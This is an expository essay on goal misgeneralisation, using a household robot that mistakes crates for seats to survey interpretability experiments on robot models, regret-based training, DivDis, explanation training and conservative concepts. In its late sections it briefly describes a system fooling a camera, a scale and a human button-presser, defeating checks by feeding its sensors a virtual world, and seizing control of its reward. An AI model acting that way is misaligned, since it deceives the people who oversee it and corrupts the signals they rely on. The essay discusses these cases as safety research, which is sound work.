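Mini and colleagues took an agent's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted its activations for the same maze without cheese. Removing this difference from the agent's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If they had only tried adding it, they might have concluded that the agent did not use this information.

The channels show where the network registers cheese. But the experiments did not vary what the cheese looked like, so they do not show which other objects would have activated the same channels, which is what matters for the crate.

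### Returning to the old place

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* applies both steps to current robot models. The researchers tested six vision-language-action models on five tasks from LIBERO-PRO and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. In the other, they kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it.

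| Model | Episodes per test | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on it | New request: closed at the scene's usual spot | New request: closed where that object stood in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
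| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

After the swap, five models closed the gripper almost only at the object's old position, and π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In the second test, which separates two possible causes, the first three models followed the scene regardless of the instruction. The instruction did affect the π models, but it mostly sent the arm to where the named object used to be.

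To check whether the models could still locate the object, the researchers next measured *attention*, the weight that one part of a network gives to another when it combines information. In π0.5, the words naming a moved object gave the image patches showing it 6.38 times as much attention as the average patch. When the instruction named a different object, the same patches got only 1.30 times the average, so how eye-catching the object was cannot fully explain the first figure. In the four other models they measured, the figure for an object's own name was between 0.79 and 1.50.

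The π models all began as PaliGemma, a model for images and text whose attention also follows moved objects. After general robot training, but before any practice on these tasks, π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability and π0.5 had kept it. Their returns to the old place therefore had at least two causes. π0 may have needed to relearn how to find a named object, whereas π0.5 could apparently find it but still reached elsewhere.

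### Cutting and strengthening the pathways

Attention is another signal that researchers can read but that the robot might not have used. In π0.5, the instruction can influence movement by two routes. The part of the model that generates movement can read image patches that have come to contain information about the object's name, and it can also read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time and repeated the test with moved objects. They used a stricter count, which excluded two tasks where the object had moved to a spot familiar from other tasks.

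| π0.5, 200 episodes | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 |

π0.5 was therefore using what it saw, but the direct route usually outweighed it. Under normal conditions the conflict is invisible, because the object is where it always was and both routes lead to the same place. With the objects in their usual positions, π0.5 closed on the right one in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to moved objects.

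The repair uses the same two blocks, without retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, each in a direction *v* that the network predicts. Let *v*₉ be the part of *v* that disappears when the main camera's image patches cannot read the names in the instruction, and *v*ₔ the part that disappears without the direct route. At each step, the method replaces *v* with

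*v* + *a* *v*₉ − *b* *v*ₔ,

with *a* set to 5 and *b* to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that positive values lead towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. If *v* is −0.3, *v*₉ is 0.2 and *v*ₔ is −0.6, the new direction is −0.3 + 1 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the arm turns towards the object.

On ten tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and completed tasks from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent, and each decision took about 50 per cent longer. The researchers chose *a* and *b* partly using episodes that also counted towards these results. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those used to choose *a* and *b*, completed tasks still rose from 13.9 to 28.2 per cent.

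The repair only strengthens a signal that is already there. It added no reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not single it out in the image, and it gave π0 only 6 reaches in 500 episodes. In one set of scenes, it rarely worked when the object was more than 30 cm from its old place. All of these tests ran in simulation with one kind of robot arm and concerned where an object was, with no doubt about what it was. For the crate, the designers could start by measuring the attention from the word "seat" to a chair and a crate in the same view. If the chair receives more attention and the arm still goes to the crate, a similar repair might be worth trying.

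### What an inserted signal carries

An intervention can change behaviour for a reason the experimenter did not intend. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them during another. This made a real robot arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never did so without the insertion, and did so in only 1 of 48 trials with a random change of the same size.

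The inserted activations carried a location rather than an idea such as "the soft toy". When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, and it took the wrong block if one was there. If designers inserted "chair" activations and the robot went to the chair, they could wrongly conclude that they had transferred the idea of a chair.

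*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. Replacing the activations for a noun can redirect the robot's arm by changing which object the model selects, but replacing those for an image patch can redirect it in the same way by changing where the model locates the original object. The researchers tell these apart by comparing pairs of scenes in which only the object or only its location changes.

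An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret too, because networks often store the same information in several places, as the maze agent did. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features associated with a concept, this had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. In some models, the robot failed altogether in many of the remaining cases, which may only mean that the change had damaged the network.

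### A test for the crate

The designers can avoid several of these problems by changing as little as possible and keeping the object in one place. Let *u* be the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1. While the robot faces a chair, they replace its activations *h* with

*h* + ((*h*꜀ − *h*) · *u*) *u*,

where *h*꜀ comes from a trial with a crate in the same spot under the same instruction. This makes the chair look like a crate to the probe and leaves everything else as it was, including most of any movement plan in the activations.

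They then need one instruction for which the difference certainly matters, such as "Bring the crate, or nothing if there isn't one." If the robot brings the chair because of the change, the change has altered something that the robot uses. They can make the same change with the instruction "Bring a proper seat, or nothing if there isn't one."

| Effect under "Bring the crate" | Effect under "Bring a proper seat" | Likely explanation |
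|---|---|---|
| Brings the chair more often | None | The network separates crates from chairs, but its choice of seats ignores the difference |
| Brings the chair more often | Brings the chair less often | The difference affects its choice of seats, but something else usually outweighs it |
| None | None | The change may have missed the activations that matter, so the test settles nothing |

In the first case, the robot needs training in which what it should bring depends on the difference between crates and chairs. In the second, the designers should look for the competing influence, as the researchers did with π0.5's direct route. Only if the probe itself fails, at several layers and with larger probes, do they have reason to suspect that the network needs to learn the difference.

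A probe for permission could also fail because the input contains no information about permission. This may be true of the camera image of an heirloom chair without its rope. If so, a probe on the raw image would also do no better than guessing.

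## Changing the training so that the categories come apart

If nothing in training distinguished crates from chairs, the designers can change the training. They can add crates themselves, have a program search for cases that separate the two, or train the robot to describe what makes something a seat. Adding crates only requires the designers to think of them. The other two methods find or explain distinctions that the designers might not have thought to include, but they require a simulator, a supply of pictures or many accurate descriptions.

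### Crates that earn nothing

A *contrast case* is a distinguishing case that designers deliberately add to training, such as a crate that a guest could sit on but that earns the robot no reward. Suppose the designers raise the share of such cases from one encounter in 1,000 to one in 20. Each mistake still carries a penalty of 1, and guests still turn down 5 per cent of good seats.

| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
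|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 encounters include none | 37% | practically zero |
| Encounters needed for a 95% chance of at least one | about 3,000 | 59 |
| Average loss per encounter from the wrong concept | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Unrewarded crates in 1,000 encounters | 1 | 50 |
| Good seats turned down in 1,000 encounters | 50 | about 48 |

The loss is now about seven times the chance variation in the average score over 1,000 encounters, so the designers would notice it. The robot also gets clearer evidence about each kind of object, because crates fail every time and chairs fail one time in 20.

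One in 20 may still not be enough, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about one in 10 in two of their three mazes.

The designers also have to choose between giving no reward for a crate and deducting something. If a crate earns 0 and doing nothing also earns 0, a robot in a house with no free chair loses nothing by bringing the crate. Suppose instead that a wrong delivery costs *c*, and the robot thinks an object is a proper seat with probability *p*. Bringing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which beats doing nothing only if

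*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The robot should bring anything that is more than 20 per cent likely to be a seat when *c* is 0.25, but it should be at least 80 per cent sure when *c* is 4. At the higher setting it will probably leave some unfamiliar stools where they are, so a heavy penalty reduces overextension partly by causing underextension.

### Why crates alone teach too little

If every contrast case is a crate, several rules fit the training equally well. Each rule in the table adds one condition to "firm, flat and knee-high".

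| Added condition | Storage crate | Plastic garden chair | Coffee table | Upholstered box seat without legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a crate | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Not plastic | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Has legs | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Made for sitting | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |

All four rules exclude the crate, so training on a thousand more crates would not help the robot choose between the rules. "Not a crate" may well be the easiest of the four to learn. If six of the 30 sittable non-members in the 200-object example are crates, a robot using that rule still accepts the other 24, and its overextension rate falls only from 100 to 80 per cent. Hill and colleagues saw something similar when their agent learned "not" from six nouns and then did worse than guessing on new nouns.

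The rules give different answers for the objects in the other three columns, and two of those objects are seats. The designers therefore need unusual members of the category as well as unusual non-members. They could write down each simple rule that fits their current training set, then add an object for which it gives the wrong answer. This works only for the rules they think of, so a robot trained on crates, coffee tables and bins may still offer a guest the window ledge or the subwoofer beside the television.

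### Searching for the worst case

A program can take over part of this search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods that look for levels, meaning particular mazes or rooms, in which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. They call the shortfall *regret*. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

*G*(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′, and *V* is the expected total reward. In a room with a crate nearby and a chair further off, a robot that brings the crate gets 0 and the best policy gets about 1, so the robot's regret is about 1. In a room with only chairs, its regret is 0.

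Regret is also 0 in an empty room, because no policy could have found a seat there. A program that selected rooms only for low reward would collect empty rooms, which teach the robot nothing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low when a level is too easy or unsolvable, and highest when it is hard but solvable.

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose greatest regret is smallest:

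min over π of [max over θ of *G*(π, θ)].

This expression does not depend on how often crates appear, so a robot with the wrong concept has a maximum regret of about 1, no matter how rare rooms with crates are.

Minimising worst-case regret provably protects against goal misgeneralisation. An agent that can see everything about its level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level. Its average regret is therefore at most ε over any mix of levels it meets later, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. Ordinary training does not guarantee this when distinguishing levels are rare.

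The guarantee covers only levels that the program can present, and it weakens when the agent can't see something that matters. For example, guests may be allowed to sit on an heirloom chair without a rope in one house but not in another that looks identical, so no single policy can be right in both.

### Mice, keys and chests

Researchers approximate minimax regret with *unsupervised environment design*, in which a second program acts as an opponent and chooses the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two versions. Both keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. *Prioritised level replay* fills the store by sampling from the ordinary mix. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to stored levels and adds the edited levels if their estimated regret is high.

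They tested these methods on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. A distinguishing level has the cheese elsewhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place. A distinguishing level separates them.
- Keys and Chests resembles the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agent went on collecting keys it didn't need. An ordinary level has three keys and ten chests, and a distinguishing level has ten keys and three chests.

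The share of distinguishing levels in the ordinary mix ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 per cent as comparisons. After training, each mouse faced 256 distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Share that ordinary training needed | Results with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
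| Keys and Chests | about 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

The poor result in Keys and Chests came from the way the program estimated regret. It usually can't calculate the best possible return, so it subtracted the mouse's recent average return in a level from the highest the mouse had ever achieved there. With only three chests in the maze, the mouse seldom did well by luck, and the highest return on record was too low. The program therefore underestimated regret in exactly the levels it should have chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best return exactly, using an algorithm that solved each maze. ACCEL then remained robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level, but nobody has such an algorithm for a real house.

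Most versions also failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because a program can't store a level it has never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, edits could do this, and ACCEL then prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. For the household robot, a suitable edit might replace a chair with a random object of the same height, though someone would still have to add crates, ledges and subwoofers to the simulator's catalogue.

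The more serious assumption is that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. If a scoring program gives 1 whenever a guest sits down, the crate earns as much as the chair, so the robot's regret is 0. The search would then pass over rooms with crates, however long it ran. Minimax regret training can make up for rare evidence, but it can't correct a scoring program that rewards the crate.

### Rooms the robot always gets wrong

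*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of estimating regret. Its mazes may contain a locked door and a key. Few random mazes require the key, because the agent can usually walk round the door. One common estimate of regret tends to favour levels where the agent did better than expected, which are seldom the hardest. Another needs at least one very successful attempt, which is rare on the hardest levels.

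Their own estimate uses the agent's predictions of its future reward along the path it took. If the predictions *V* are accurate and the same action always has the same result, then, leaving out discounting,

regret ≥ max over *n* of [reward up to step *n* + *V*(*sₙ*)] − *V*(*s*₀).

Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 once it has crossed the room, but then makes a mistake and earns nothing. Because it reached a position worth 0.8, the best policy must be worth at least 0.8 from the start, so the robot's regret is at least 0.5. Mead and colleagues average a refined version of this estimate over the whole path. They report that it outperformed earlier estimates, particularly when combined with a generator that builds each part of a maze only when it comes into the agent's view. That generator's advantage over methods based on random levels grew with the size of the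 maze. These experiments tested how well agents solve difficult mazes, so they don't show directly whether the agents learn the intended goal more often.

The new estimate might single out the crate, because a robot standing beside it expects a reward that doesn't come. But the predictions can also be too high in unsolvable levels. To exclude those, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A robot that brings the crate every time has never solved the room with the crate, so the program would discard that room, even though the designers need it.

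*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels with a different score, *learnability*, which has the same weakness. Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate in a level, so it is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. A room where the robot picks the chair once in 100 attempts scores about 0.01, and one where it never does scores 0. Random exploration early in training may produce a few successes before the habit forms. The designers could also keep a separate list of rooms where the robot always fails but a person with the same controls succeeds.

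### Learning two rules and asking which is right

An earlier approach does not need new scenes. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from the fact that several rules can fit the same labels, and have one network learn more than one of them. In their running example, every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could classify the pictures by animal or by background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right. The method, called DivDis, works as follows:

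1. Give the network two outputs, called *heads*, and train both to get every labelled picture right.
2. At the same time, show it unlabelled pictures from the setting where it will be used, and train the heads to give answers there that are statistically independent of each other.
3. Ask people to label the few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

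In the second step, Lee and colleagues train the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that always contradicts the other relies on the same feature. They measure dependence by *mutual information*, which is 0 when knowing one head's answer doesn't help you predict the other's.

They tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in every training picture. DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. When two heads were trained without the second step and the better one was chosen in the same way, it was right 36.0 per cent of the time on its worst combination. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

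The demand for independence does not suit household seats, because sittable objects are much more likely than others to belong to the intended category. In the 200-object example, 40 per cent of the objects are sittable and 30 per cent belong to the intended category. If the two properties were independent, 200 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 24 objects would have both, but 50 do. Training the heads towards independence would therefore push at least one of them away from the rule it should learn.

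Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how accuracy depends on how often the two rules disagree on the unlabelled pictures. DivDis worked best when they disagreed on half of the pictures, and a similar method, D-BAT, worked best when they disagreed on all of them. At other proportions, either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and both are expected to fall to chance when the rules never disagree. Using the second-best choice of network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding more heads brought no meaningful improvement.

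Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, relax the requirement. Their method trains the heads to disagree only on the pictures where they already disagree most. The designers need only a lower limit on how often the rules differ, not the exact rate. "Sittable" and the intended category differ on 40 of the 200 objects, or 20 per cent, so a limit of 10 per cent would be safe. That limit would be too high for ordinary photographs if the two differed on only one per cent of them. Across six datasets of images and text, the version with a 10 per cent limit did best when the true rate was 10 per cent, but it lost accuracy as the rate rose. The version with a 50 per cent limit did badly whenever the true rate was below 50 per cent.

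The robot's unlabelled pictures could come from the random sample of homes that the designers photographed for their test, provided they keep the test objects separate. If the heads disagreed about a window ledge that nobody had thought to list, the designers would label it and add ledges to the contrast cases. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method that needs no separate unlabelled pictures, but then the designers would notice the ledge only if it was already in the training data. These methods produce classifiers, so the designers would still have to build the chosen rule into the robot's reward or its choice of objects.

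### Explaining the reward in words

A person teaching a child about seats would probably just say that the crate is for storing things. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can similarly help agents trained by reward. Their agents moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In one experiment, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the agents could not tell from the reward which of these mattered.

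During training, a program also produced sentences about just one of the three features, for example that the chosen object was the only square one. The agent had to predict each sentence as an extra output of its network. It was not instructed to use the sentences when choosing an object, and the reward stayed the same.

In the test, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, while the fourth had no odd feature. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Those trained on explanations of a single feature chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, in three runs for each condition, and did not need explanations during the test. Learning to predict the word "square" presumably made the network represent shape clearly, and the part that chose actions then used that representation. Lampinen and colleagues found that giving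 agents the explanations as input worked less well than having agents predict them.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with agents that never acted during training and only imitated an expert's recorded choices. These agents also generalised by whichever feature the explanations named. This is encouraging for vision-language-action models, which learn largely from recordings. But the rooms were far simpler than a house, and a program wrote the explanations, which were always correct.

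### Whether a purpose works like a shape

Squareness is visible, but whether an object was made for sitting depends on its history. The objects in the 2022 experiment also varied in a way that a set of seats may not. The odd object was always unique in all three ways, but its colour and shape changed between rooms, so it might be a red square in one and a blue triangle in the next. Because the agent could not predict "square" from the colour, it had to learn to recognise squares.

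Suppose the designers attach the sentence "This was made for sitting" to every successful delivery, and every object the robot delivers has a flat top. The robot can then predict the sentence from the flat top, or repeat it without looking at the object. The explanation would be confounded with the same feature as the reward, so it would teach the robot nothing new.

To avoid this, the designers need sentences that name different purposes for objects with similar tops, such as "This was made for storage" for the crate and "This was made to put drinks on" for the coffee table. The robot could describe each object as it passes, without having to deliver it or lose reward over it, much as the agents in the 2022 experiments described the object in front of them before choosing. Captioned photographs could supply many more examples, and a vision-language-action model has usually learned from such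 captions already. Explanations would then only have to link the reward to a distinction that the network can already make.

None of the experiments that separated colour, shape and texture used explanations of an object's purpose. The 2022 paper counts statements of purpose as explanations, such as turning on an oven "to prepare for baking", but this is the purpose of the agent's action rather than of an object. The same kind of explanation for the crate would be "Bringing this lets the guest sit down", which is true but would reinforce the wrong concept. Designers who want the agent to categorise objects by purpose have to name what the object was made for.

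Words may also influence the behaviour of current robots less than expected. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute this to an imbalance in the training data, where a recording may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. The part of the model that generates movement starts training with random weights and soon learns to predict the movement from the image alone.

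Their remedy is to train that part on images and movements alone, and only then add the instructions. In a pick-and-place test, this raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56 to 84 per cent. On LIBERO-PRO, their stronger version completed 27 per cent of tasks on average, against 11 per cent for π0.5. In the set of tasks about objects, when the instruction named a different object, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for π0.5. Xu and colleagues tested instructions that name objects and actions, so their results don't show how a robot would respond to words about purpose. The robot also receives its instructions as input, whereas the odd-one-out agents learned more from sentences they had to produce. Adding a description of each object in view would at least give the robot many different sentences in every recording instead of one.

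### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | What the designers must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast cases | Unusual objects and a correct score for each | Kinds of object that nobody thought of |
| Regret-based training | A simulator and a reward that is right in unusual rooms | Rooms that the generator can't build or that the robot always gets wrong |
| Several rules and a few labels | Unlabelled pictures in which the rules differ | Differences that the pictures don't show |
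| Explanations | Correct sentences that name a range of purposes | Purposes that the network can't connect with anything it sees |

Contrast cases are probably the best place to start, since a few dozen objects from second-hand shops cost less than a realistic simulator. They do take up training time, for example one encounter in every 20. DivDis roughly doubles the computation in each training step but may need only a handful of labels. Explanations take little work if a program can write them from a simulator's records, but a lot if people have to write one for each of thousands of recordings.

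The remedies also support one another. Disagreement between heads can reveal new contrast cases, which keep the word "storage" from always appearing with the same crate. But suppose a family keeps one ordinary dining chair empty because it belonged to a grandparent who has died. The designers don't know about this chair, and a generator that varies height, material and position can't produce it, because it differs from the chairs around it only in what it means to the family. Photographs and captions don't record that difference either.

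*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in some later one, goal misgeneralisation remains possible. More training in the same situations can't rule it out, because an agent with either goal would perform optimally in all of them.

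## Limiting the concept when the agent acts

However well it is trained, the robot will eventually reach an object whose category its training left unclear, such as the grandparent's empty chair. The designers cannot add another contrast case at that point. The robot can keep to objects that closely resemble known seats, ask someone, or leave the object alone. Keeping to familiar objects means missing some good stools, asking takes up people's time, and leaving everything alone means the guest has no seat.

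### A simple rule that admits little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that AI systems should learn *conservative concepts*, which are simple rules that cover the known examples while admitting as few other things as possible. In his illustration, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown category of numbers, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing new, but it just lists the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" falls between these extremes, as does the slightly longer and narrower "prime numbers from 3 to 19".

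The definition leaves open how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule. One way to settle this is to choose the rule with the lowest score

*D* + λ log₂ *N*,

where *D* is the length of the rule's description, *N* is how many numbers up to 100 it accepts, and λ sets how heavily breadth counts against it. The lengths in this table are invented.

| Rule | *D* | *N* | Score, λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
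|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 5 | 50 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 61.4 | 117.9 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 12 | 9 | 15.2 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 75.4 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 15 | 7 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 71.1 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 27 | 4 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 |

Each of the four rules wins at one setting of λ. The examples do not determine λ, so somebody has to choose it.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) with a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make a screwdriver. If it used the simplest rule for what counts as a screwdriver, it might make a tiny one, because those are cheap to make. The narrowest rule would count only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, so it could make nothing. They wanted a rule in between, but wrote that it was not yet clear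 what a reasonable conservative concept is, or whether people's intuitions about conservatism pick out one kind of thing.

They also considered having a second network compare each new screwdriver with real ones. But a system may be much better at telling screwdrivers apart than at making them, so it might reject everything it makes over small differences, such as the shade of paint. The household robot avoids this problem because it only has to choose among existing objects.

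### Burritos and crates

Yudkowsky's main example is the *burrito problem*, in which a powerful AI system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a counterexample, but the system might then learn to avoid botulinum and still use ricin. If they added ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine. The designers of the household robot had the same trouble when it learned "not a crate". A conservative rule could exclude poisons that nobody had thought of, because none of the five good burritos contained poison.

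Suppose all the robot's known seats are chairs with legs and a back. A conservative rule would require both and reject the crate, the upturned bin and the window ledge, even though nobody had labelled any of them. Suppose also that 12 of the 50 usable seats in the 200-object example are stools, benches and pouffes. Of the six chairs that guests may not use, the rule can exclude the one with a rope across it, because no known seat had a rope, but the other five look like ordinary chairs.

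| Rule | Accepted | Members among them | Precision | Recall | Overextension rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest can sit on it | 80 | 50 | 62.5% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Conservative | 43 | 38 | 88.4% | 63.3% | 17% |

The conservative robot makes far fewer wrong deliveries but skips all 12 of the less typical seats. If a family buys a new kind of stool, the robot will ignore that too. The designers could add a stool to the examples, but the rule could then no longer require a back, and "legs and a flat top" also describes the coffee table. They could avoid this by keeping separate rules for chairs and stools, but that would make the concept less simple.

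Yudkowsky also applied the idea to plans. A conservative plan for a burrito would use ingredients from a shop and ordinary cooking, and the system could show any unusual step to a person for approval. This would be useful after the robot learned to turn things over. None of its known seats began as a bin, so turning over a bin to make a seat would count as an unusual step.

### Causes behind the camera image

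A narrow rule about images isn't enough, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Yudkowsky wanted the system to draw its boundary around the things that caused its past observations. A conservative seat concept should likewise cover chairs rather than camera images of chairs. Otherwise, a life-size poster of a dining chair would count as a seat.

Taylor and colleagues worked through a case in which a system must put a sandwich in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. In state *A* there is a sandwich. In state *B* the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has fooled the person into pressing the button. The readings are identical. Taylor and colleagues propose to start from a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich, and to score any other state *S* by

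*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²,

where φ reduces a state to a short list of numbers. It is a state abstraction, and the score works only if it keeps *A* and *B* apart. An abstraction that kept only what predicts the button could merge them. Taylor and colleagues would instead choose φ to keep whatever helps to predict future observations, because moving the camera would reveal the paper in *B* but not in *A*.

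They point out that a capable system could defeat this by connecting its sensors to a virtual world that never shows signs of being virtual. But just before the switch, it could still have looked round the room and found no sandwich. They therefore suggest using features that cannot change abruptly, so that the state after the switch stays close to the state before it. They propose this as a research direction that needs both theory and experiments.

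An abstraction of this kind would let the household robot tell crates from stools even if guests sat on both, because only the crate has a lid that opens. It might even help the robot tell the grandparent's chair from the similar chairs around it, since the family would react differently if a guest sat there, but the robot would need some evidence from which to predict that reaction.

### A checker that people can run

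In a discussion of the burrito problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) objected that the proposal combined two different hopes. People might hope that the system extends "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which he felt hopeless about. Or they might define a burrito as whatever passes a checker, a procedure they can actually run, and hope only that the system makes no mistakes about the result. With a checker, he saw little need for explicit work on conservative concepts, because an agent rewarded by the checker will learn "definitely a burrito" anyway if that concept is easy to learn.

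Yudkowsky replied that generalising narrowly from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal test, which would have to detect every poison that people could find with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the agent could not seize control of the reward or use a poison unknown to the checker's builders. Christiano answered that the crucial question was how much more capable than the agent the judge had to be. If a modest advantage is enough, the judge could check about 1 per cent of the burritos, using 50 times the agent's resources on each. He thought a modest advantage was probably enough but wasn't certain, and called finding a strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach.

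In another exchange, Christiano suggested that the agent produce whatever is most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like thing possible. Yudkowsky doubted this would be enough. An agent that had seen stale burritos as counterexamples might go to extremes to remove every trace of staleness, or present an object whose appearance made people certain it was a burrito. He allowed that weighing many hypotheses about what makes a good burrito might be a form of conservatism.

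Seats are an easier case for Christiano's view than burritos, because the host can look at a crate and say no. When the question is permission, the host's answer nearly defines the category. But random checks would seldom help. If one encounter in 1,000 is a distinguishing case and the host checks 1 per cent of encounters, the host will check a distinguishing case about once in 100,000 encounters. The robot therefore needs to show the host doubtful cases.

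### Noticing that the examples do not decide

Taylor and colleagues call this companion problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. The system must detect cases that its training leaves undecided and consult a person only about those. They retell a parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better learner would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and would ask a person about such cases.

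One approach is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every rule that fits its examples, answers only when those rules agree, and otherwise asks for the answer. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with *n* rules needs at most *n* − 1 questions if the answers are correct.

The four rules that excluded the storage crate are a small example. Each added one condition to "firm, flat and knee-high": "not a crate", "not plastic", "has legs" or "made for sitting". All four exclude the crate, so the robot can reject it without asking. A plastic garden chair fits every rule except "not plastic", so the robot asks about it, and the answer "yes" eliminates that rule. A coffee table fits the remaining rules except "made for sitting", so the robot asks a second question, and the answer "no" leaves only "made for sitting".

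The guarantee holds only if one of the rules on the list is right, and "made for sitting" could be on the list only if the robot could detect it. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, not for anything like a large neural network. DivDis uses two disagreeing heads to apply a rougher version of the same idea, and it works with neural networks.

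They also suggest that a conservative concept could include only what is unambiguously a member. If all four rules are still possible, the robot would bring a wooden dining chair without asking, but would ask about the garden chair, the coffee table and the box seat. This avoids choosing λ, but the result now depends on which rules the designers included.

### When the old features separate

A narrow concept gives no guidance when the world changes so much that the concept's defining features stop occurring together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients. Franklin and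 colleagues call such a change *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, as people did when they adopted brain death. The landowners in Sotala's example faced a similar choice when aircraft arrived.

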